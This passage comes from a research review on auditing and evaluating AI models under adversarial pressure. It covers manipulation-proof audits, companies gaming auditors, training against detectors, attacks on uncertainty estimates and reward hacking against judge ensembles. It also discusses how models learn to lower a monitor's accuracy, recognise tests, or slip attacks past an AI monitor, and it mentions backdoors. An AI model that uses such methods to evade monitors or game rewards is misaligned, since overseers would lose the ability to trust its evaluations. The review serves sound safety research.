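Christiano agreed that this settled the number of requests when the predictor keeps explicit weights on hypotheses and people answer consistently. But he thought ε/δ might well be 2¹⁰⁰ or more, because a harmful hypothesis could be simpler to describe than the true one. Cohen expected the harmful one to be harder to describe, since it has to work out the true answer and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that a part of a program is not always simpler to specify than the whole.

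A learner also needs some structure in the answers it is learning. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proved that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy comes from a class that standard online methods can learn, the rate of asking can fall to zero. All these guarantees depend on a known class of hypotheses, so they leave open Christiano's question about opaque predictors.

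### Audits that a company cannot game afterwards

A regulator auditing a company's model may know which family the model belongs to, such as linear classifiers. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) studies how to use that knowledge when the company might change its model after the audit. The new model must give the same answers to the audit's queries, because the regulator can repeat them, but it can differ everywhere else. An audit is *manipulation-proof* to within ε if the regulator's estimate of the audited property is within ε of the property's value for every model in the family that fits the recorded answers.

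Suppose applicants' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a lender approves everyone at or above some threshold, and a regulator wants to know the share of applicants approved. The regulator first queries a score of 0.5. If the lender approves, the threshold is at most 0.5, so the regulator queries 0.25 next, and so on. Each answer halves the interval that contains the threshold, so after ten queries it is 1/1,024 wide. If the lender later adopts another threshold that fits the ten answers, the approval rate changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Ten random queries would leave an interval about 0.18 wide on average, and narrowing it to a thousandth would take about 2,000.

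This guarantee holds only if the lender uses a threshold. If the threshold is 0.3, the search never queries a score above 0.5. A lender that also rejected everyone between 0.8 and 0.9 would give the same ten answers, and the estimated approval rate would be wrong by ten percentage points.

For other families, Yan and Zhang treat the audit as a game in which an opponent always gives the answer that leaves the regulator the most work. The regulator picks the query that minimises the number of further queries needed in the worst case. No deterministic strategy has a better worst case, but computing that number even approximately is intractable in general. They also give a practical randomised algorithm that uses somewhat more queries.

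A manipulation-proof audit can provably require far more queries than one that only has to be accurate for the current model. In a group of 1,000 people where any pattern of approvals is possible, about 24 random queries estimate the approval rate to within 25 percentage points with 90% confidence. To guarantee that accuracy even if the company later changes its model, the regulator has to query 500 people, because the company can change its answer for everyone else.

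Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, learn only how a model treats one group compared with another, without reconstructing the model. This answers a question Yan and Zhang left open about how many queries such an audit needs. Ajarra and Basu's method can also handle a model owner who falsifies some answers to hide unfairness, as long as the chance of falsifying each part of an answer is below one half.

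### When the model can fit any labels

Large models can fit almost any set of answers, so knowing the family may not narrow the possibilities. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved that if every labelling of the inputs is possible, no active strategy gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The property in their proof is the approval rate in group A minus that in group B, which can range from −1 to 1. Let a and b be the fractions of each group that the auditor has queried. Among the models that fit the answers, the property can still vary by

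2 − a − b.

The company makes the property as high as possible by approving every unqueried person in group A and rejecting every unqueried person in group B. It makes the property as low as possible by doing the reverse. The queried answers are the same in both cases, so they cancel when the lowest value is subtracted from the highest, leaving (1 − a) + (1 − b). This difference doesn't depend on the answers or on which members of each group the auditor queried.

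An auditor can choose people at random within each group without widening the range, but the split of queries between groups affects it. With 300 people in A and 700 in B, splitting 100 queries in proportion to group size leaves a range of 1.8, while using all 100 on A leaves 1.67.

The same reasoning applies to a failure rate. Suppose a target passes all 50 tests that an evaluator chooses from a pool of 1,000, and could then become any model that still passes those 50. Its failure rate on the pool could then be anything from 0 to 95%, however the evaluator chose the tests. A random sample still gives a good estimate for the model tested, but that estimate may not hold for later models, so the evaluator would need a fresh random sample to measure those.

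Godinot and colleagues extend the result to models that can fit any audit set and still make few mistakes on the remaining inputs, but their printed bound does not support this. If the auditor queries the same fraction s of both groups, the bound becomes −2ε(1 − s), where ε here means the model's error rate on the remaining inputs. The range can never be negative, so this bound rules nothing out. Counting the mistakes directly shows that, for two groups of equal size, the range is at least 2(1 − s)(1 − 2ε). With s at 10% and ε at 5%, that is at least 1.62, compared with at most 1.8 for random sampling, so even the best active strategy could do only slightly better.

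The experiments used linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees on three tabular datasets. On two of the datasets, the most flexible models left nearly the largest possible range after an audit of 10% of the data. The most accurate models were usually much easier to audit. But in most cases, a company could switch to the settings that were hardest to audit and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

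### Hiding which answers count

A company can also lie during the audit. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam ads and deleted the ads those searches would find. In an ordinary audit of 400 people, half from each group, changing one answer moves the approval gap by half a percentage point, so a company one percentage point over the limit has to change only two answers to pass.

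They propose hiding the audit queries among a larger set of candidates. The company labels all the candidates, say 2,000, and commits to its answers. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them by *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones. For a company whose true gap on the candidates is d, with limit ε, changing

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n)) × N

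answers is enough to pass with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the size of the smaller group in the hidden sample, and N is its size among the candidates. For a 95% chance of passing in the example, this comes to 220 changes instead of two.

The proof shows that 220 changes are enough, but the company may need fewer. If approval rates are near one half and the limit is ten percentage points, a normal approximation gives about 85. The table adds five *canaries*, which are queries whose true answers the auditor already knows. The calculation assumes an 80% chance that the company fails to recognise each one.

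| Audit | Answers changed | Share changed | Chance that a canary exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known queries, sure to pass | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden queries, about even odds of passing | 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Hidden queries, 95% chance of passing (approximation) | 85 of 2,000 | 4.3% | 16% |
| Hidden queries, 95% chance of passing (proved sufficient) | 220 of 2,000 | 11% | 37% |

Detection depends on the share of answers changed, so a larger candidate set does not improve it by itself. Detection improves because the company doesn't know which answers will count and must leave a safety margin. The paper's detection rates for real datasets, often about double those of an ordinary audit, may be too high because they use the larger, proved number of changes.

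The auditor in this protocol samples uniformly. If the auditor instead used an error predictor to choose the hidden queries, and the company could copy that predictor, it could guess many of the queries and much of the benefit would disappear.

### Validating with a detector or training against it

A developer can use a detector of bad behaviour, such as an error predictor, in two ways. It can train the target until the detector no longer flags it, or train without the detector, apply it at the end and discard any model that fails. The argument for the second is that training never rewards the target for evading the detector, so the detector should stay as accurate as before.

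Suppose, for illustration, that half of all training runs produce a bad model, and that the detector passes 90% of good models and 10% of bad ones. Out of 100 runs, 45 good models and 5 bad ones pass, so 10% of the released models are bad, and the developer needs an average of two runs per release.

Suppose instead that the developer keeps training each rejected model until it passes, so that all 100 models are released. The 45 bad models that the detector caught either become good or become better at evading it. If half of them become good, about 28% of the released models are bad. If 40 of them do, the figure is 10%, the same as with validation, and the developer discards no runs. Training against the detector is therefore safer than validation only if it fixes more than eight ninths of the bad models that the detector catches. Retraining the detector whenever the target changes, as the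 multicalibration theorem requires, could increase the share of these models that become good.

One objection is that validation is also a form of selection. Fresh runs of the same procedure don't make the detector less accurate, but if 99% of runs produce bad models, about 92% of the models that pass will be bad. A developer who gets a pass after many failures should therefore doubt it. In practice, developers also change their methods after a failure. If they tried 20 methods that all produced bad models, there would be an 88% chance that at least one passed. This selection gets stronger with every attempt, but it is much weaker than the selection from thousands of training steps that each adjust the whole model.

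The 10% figure may also be too low. A developer can measure it only on models already known to be bad, perhaps ones made bad on purpose. A capable target that recognises the test might pass much more often, even if no one trained it against the detector.

### Using the model's own information to find its failures

The methods above treat the target as a black box. *Eliciting bad contexts* is a research proposal on whether evaluators could use information inside a model to construct inputs on which it would misbehave. For example, an agent may write safe code in one situation but insert a security hole in a related one, and something in its weights must determine the difference. The task is to find the second situation given the first.

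The task resembles asking Christiano's predictor where it will err, except that the evaluator can examine the model's internals and the proposal assumes that the evaluator will recognise bad behaviour on seeing it. The evaluator can then easily check a proposed input by running the model on it. This approach could be used to find signals that make an AI monitor ignore an attack, or counterarguments that models trained to debate each other have learned to avoid.

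One possible method is to locate patterns of internal activity that produce bad behaviour, then adjust an input step by step until it triggers one of them. Researchers have techniques for each part, but according to the proposal, none yet solves the whole problem.

Commenters pointed out that, with enough optimisation, an attacker can get almost any language model to produce almost any output. One cited a finding that an attacker who controls the numerical representation of a single input token can dictate about 124 output tokens half of the time. The existence of a bad input is therefore weak evidence of how a model would behave without an attacker. Restricting the search to plausible text would help, though the proposal's supporters concede that it is hard to separate jailbreaks precisely from a model's own tendency to misbehave.

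There may also be no stored list of bad situations to extract, because a model might decide whether to misbehave only by reasoning through the situation in front of it. One commenter suggested searching instead for believable scenarios in which the model reasons coherently and then behaves badly. Another had worked on a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model to behave badly, then searches for inputs that make the original respond like the copy. Matching the copy's responses had proved a more effective search target than forcing the model to produce particular words.

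## Experiments: error estimates under adversarial optimisation

A brief search found no experiment that trains a target's weights against the error predictor that chooses its tests. AISI's research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes something similar, a loop in which one side trains a model against an inspector and the other side keeps patching the inspector. The agenda lists this among the questions on which AISI knows of no prior work.

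The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments in which attackers altered a model's inputs, developers optimised a model's outputs against learned judges, or people wrote examples to get past a classifier.

### Altered inputs

Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, made tiny changes to photographs so that image classifiers became less confident in their correct answers and more confident in their wrong ones. The attack never changes an answer, so someone who monitors only the classifier's accuracy would not notice it. The attacker must know which answers are correct or have another model that can guess this well.

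The experiments tested two kinds of attacker on 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. One attacker knows everything about the classifier, while the other sees only its answers and uses ten stand-in networks to work out how to change the images.

To measure the damage, Galil and El-Yaniv rank the images by confidence, keep only the most confident fraction, and average the error rate on the kept images over all possible fractions. The table shows the result for EfficientNetB0, which classifies 77.7% of the images correctly with or without the attack. At that accuracy, a perfect ranking would score 2.7%, a random one 22.3% and the worst possible one 55.8%.

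| Largest change to a pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) | Attacker sees only the answers | Attacker knows the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.0005 | 7.9% | 29.2% |
| 0.005 | 18.5% | 55.3% |
| 0.05 | 30.1% | – |

A change of 0.005 is just over one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. With changes of that size, the attacker with full knowledge reversed the ranking almost completely. Of the 20% of answers that the classifier was most confident about, nearly all were wrong.

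Disagreement scores were just as vulnerable. One experiment used dropout to get ten slightly different predictions for each image and took their variance as the uncertainty. For the classifier MobileNetV2, the attack raised the average error rate from 12.0% to 62.4%, close to the 64% or so that the worst possible ranking would score.

SelectiveNet, another system they attacked, is closer to a learned error predictor. It is a classifier with an extra output, the selector, that learns which images to reject as too uncertain. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, accepted 65% of the images and got 0.12% of those wrong. After an attack of size 0.005, it got 7.96% of the accepted images wrong. Its error rate on all images was 5.17%, so the accepted images now contained about 99.8% of its errors, up from about 1.5%.

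Galil and El-Yaniv achieved this by attacking the classifier's own confidence. Attacking the selector directly did slightly less damage (7.47%). An attacker may therefore be able to mislead a predictor without attacking it directly, at least when the predictor shares most of its network with the target model, as in Yoo and Kweon's design. A separate assessor might be harder to mislead this way, but the experiments did not include one.

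These attacks require access to the pool, so an evaluator who writes the test questions and keeps them private would be safe. An evaluator who takes the pool from users' requests or from the company under test might not be.

An attacker with access to the pool can also add inputs designed to be selected. In an experiment in *Adversarial Learning* (2017), a classifier chose its training examples by uncertainty, and an attacker supplied examples that the classifier would be unsure about. The attack made the classifier less accurate for the first 15 labels, even though every label was correct. It had little effect on a nearly opposite selection rule, but that rule tended to pick too many examples from one class.

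### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that someone has altered to cause errors. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked a version of EfficientNetB0 trained this way and concluded that the training gave no significant protection. Their results show some protection against the smallest changes, though. With changes of 0.0005 and full knowledge of the model, the average error rate rose to 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. With changes of 0.005, it rose to 57.0%, slightly higher than for the ordinary version. They suspect that the usual training examples are unsuitable because those examples involve larger changes that push the model into a different answer.

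Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, using 23 adversarially trained image models. Their attacker knew the model but not the right answers, and tried to make the entropy of each prediction as high or as low as possible. The changes to the images were up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, several times larger than Galil and El-Yaniv's 0.005.

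The gap between the highest and lowest entropy that the attacker could reach averaged between 0.34 and 0.92 for the CIFAR-10 models, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.30, and between 1.35 and 2.27 for the ImageNet models, where the maximum is 6.91. Another CIFAR-10 model had a gap of only 0.15, but Ledda and colleagues consider that result unreliable because the model's design interferes with the attack. They did not run the same test on undefended models, but they cite their earlier work, in which small changes to images could make such models more certain about unfamiliar images than about any familiar one.

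Some of this stability comes from underconfidence. For two classes and idealised training, Ledda and colleagues prove that if the true probability of a class is z and an attacker can shift the model's prediction by β, adversarial training leads the model to predict

z − β(2z − 1).

With z at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the model predicts 0.74. A model that starts out this uncertain is harder to push into overconfidence, but its self-estimate is also wrong without an attack. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable gap classified 86% of unaltered images correctly, yet its confidence was about 39 percentage points too low on average. A model that gave every image the same entropy would have a gap of zero but would be useless for choosing tests.

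For choosing tests, the ranking of inputs matters more than the gap. Ledda and colleagues tested the ranking of uncertainty with images from classes that the models had never seen, though they did not measure whether wrong answers still ranked above right ones. Before the attack, each of six models had an 82% to 84% chance of giving a random unfamiliar image a higher entropy than a familiar one. After an attack on the unfamiliar images, the chance was 64% to 68% for five of the models and 35% for the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. The sixth resisted ordinary attacks about as well as some of the others, so resistance to ordinary attacks does not reliably predict how well the uncertainty ranking will hold up.

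### Outputs that fool several judges at once

A developer can have a language model write many answers to a question and keep the one a learned judge scores highest. The more answers the model writes, the more likely it is that the judge overrates the one kept. Averaging the scores of several judges helps only if the judges overrate different answers.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much it helps. Suppose there are J judges, each with an error of variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

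σ² [1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J].

Their expected disagreement, which is the variance of the J scores around their average, is

σ² (J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J,

provided that no judge is generally more generous than the others on that question. The two expressions always add up to σ². With four judges, σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the error variance is 0.625 and the disagreement is 0.375. If ρ rises to 0.9, the error variance is 0.925 and the disagreement only 0.075, so the judges agree more while their average gets worse. However many judges there are, the error variance cannot fall below ρσ² if ρ is positive.

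A search can exploit whatever error is left. Let v be the variance of the average score's error. If large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution, the best-scoring of K answers is overrated by at most

√(2v log K)

on average, leaving aside any constant bias on that question. For 32 answers and ρ = 0.5, this limit is 2.63 with one judge, 2.08 with four and 1.86 with an unlimited number. Raising the number of answers from 32 to about 1,000 would bring the limit for unlimited judges back up to 2.63.

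Afrin and Shihab also prove that an evaluator cannot detect the judges' shared errors from their scores alone. If every judge overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better. An evaluator who chooses tests where the judges disagree would therefore tend to skip the outputs that this kind of search favours. Finding those outputs requires outside information about quality, such as expert labels.

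One experiment tested ensembles by using five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A very small model, SmolLM2-360M, wrote the answers and got at least one right for 37% of the problems. Choosing by the judges' average score gave a right answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. The ensemble's result was 2.8 percentage points higher than the average result of the five judges used singly (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). Averaging also clearly reduced how much the scores overrated the chosen answers. Lowering the score of answers on which the judges disagreed was not significantly better than simple averaging.

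In a separate experiment, Afrin and Shihab found that four judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's mistakes look like errors shared by all four.

Choosing the best of 32 answers is weak optimisation compared with training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) first gave Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, preference training with a weak, medium or strong penalty for departing from its original behaviour. They then trained it to raise its average score from three reward models with 1.7 billion parameters each. They report that a stronger penalty led to more reward hacking in this second stage, contrary to the usual argument that it makes hacking less likely. Their measure of damage, which adds up the periods when the learned reward had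 grown by more than the true accuracy, was 31, 43 and 146 from the weakest penalty to the strongest. The standard deviation of the three reward models' scores averaged 1.80, 2.03 and 2.09 in the same order.

This is weak evidence about how ensembles behave under optimisation. The study has only three settings and reports neither error bars nor the number of training steps. It gives one average disagreement per setting, so it does not show whether disagreement rose or fell as the model learned to exploit the reward models.

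The damage measure is also fragile because it divides each reward by its starting value before comparing them. At the weakest penalty, the difference reached about minus three million, probably because the model got no problems right in its first batch. A negative difference means that true accuracy grew by more than the learned reward, but Sahoo and colleagues interpret it as the learned reward overestimating performance.

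*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) reports experiments in which models penalised by a fixed monitor learned to lower its accuracy. An error predictor that only chooses tests puts no such pressure on the target. The pressure would begin if a developer rewarded low predicted error, or kept only the versions of the target that did well on the chosen tests.

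### Attacking and retraining a classifier

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) measured what retraining can achieve. The researchers trained a classifier to filter a story-writing model's output by rejecting any sentence in which a character gets hurt. The classifier was in effect an error predictor for that model, with injuries counted as errors.

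They hired contractors to write passages that contained an injury but that the classifier would accept, and retrained it on them. They repeated this with paraphrases written by GPT-3, and again with passages that contractors wrote using a tool that suggested word changes. By the end, about 19,000 of the 166,210 training passages came from these attacks.

| Measure | Original classifier | After three rounds |
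|---|---|---|
| Minutes per successful attack, with the tool | 13 | 26 |
| Minutes per successful attack, without the tool | 20 | 44 |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Retraining doubled the time an attack took, but contractors could still attack the final classifier successfully in less than half an hour. The classifiers from before and after retraining showed no difference on the ordinary test set of 100,033 passages. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were ones that retraining had not fixed.

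Attack time depends on the attacker as well as the classifier. Researchers on the team used the same tool as the contractors and found more blatant failures. Nobody trained the story-writing model to get injuries past the classifier, so the experiment measures how well retraining works against people who succeed a few times an hour. By contrast, training a target against a predictor could involve thousands of updates.

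Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model to do the attacking, but failed. Language models have since become much better at writing hard test questions, as in the searches by Brown and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues. However, AISI cites a 2024 study in which adversarial training sometimes made backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) worse, and asks whether that result holds more generally.

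### Remedies for test selection

Using predictors with unrelated errors gave partial protection in Galil and El-Yaniv's experiments. With changes of 0.0005 and full knowledge, their attack raised the average error rate from 7.0% to 26.9% for a single ResNet50 network, but only from 6.3% to 13.4% for an ensemble of ten. With changes of 0.005, the ensemble's rate rose to 51.1%, close to the single network's 55.5%.

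Keeping the predictor's design secret may also help. When the attacker could see only the answers of a five-network ensemble, changes of 0.005 raised the average error rate to 27.9% if the attacker's stand-in networks shared the ensemble's design, and to 18.2% if they didn't.

Wong and colleagues tested an ideal case by simulating monitors whose mistakes were random. With 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors prevented reward hacking at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A model cannot learn to exploit mistakes that have no pattern. But the researchers simulated the monitors by randomly flipping the true labels, which an evaluator would not have.

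Retraining a predictor is harder when it also chooses the tests, because it rarely selects the failures it needs to learn from. Ziegler and colleagues collected such failures by paying people to look for them.

Random tests are another source. None of these experiments measured them as a remedy, but the SelectiveNet results show how they might help. The network misclassifies about 517 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. The table shows how many failures an evaluator with 200 labels would expect to find, based on the published error rates.

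| Images the evaluator labels | Failures found before the attack | Failures found after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Only images that the selector rejects | 29 | 0.1 |
| Random images | 10 | 10 |
| Half from each | 20 | 5 |

An evaluator who expected 29 failures and found none would realise something was wrong, even without random tests. A more careful attacker would leave most of the expected failures in place and hide a few others where the predictor's scores are low. Random tests could find these hidden failures, but a small sample would often miss them all, as in the 1,000-test example.

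Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier is a more extreme case. Finding one injury that it missed would take about 50,000 labels on randomly sampled ordinary passages, whereas a contractor with the tool could write a passage containing one in 26 minutes.
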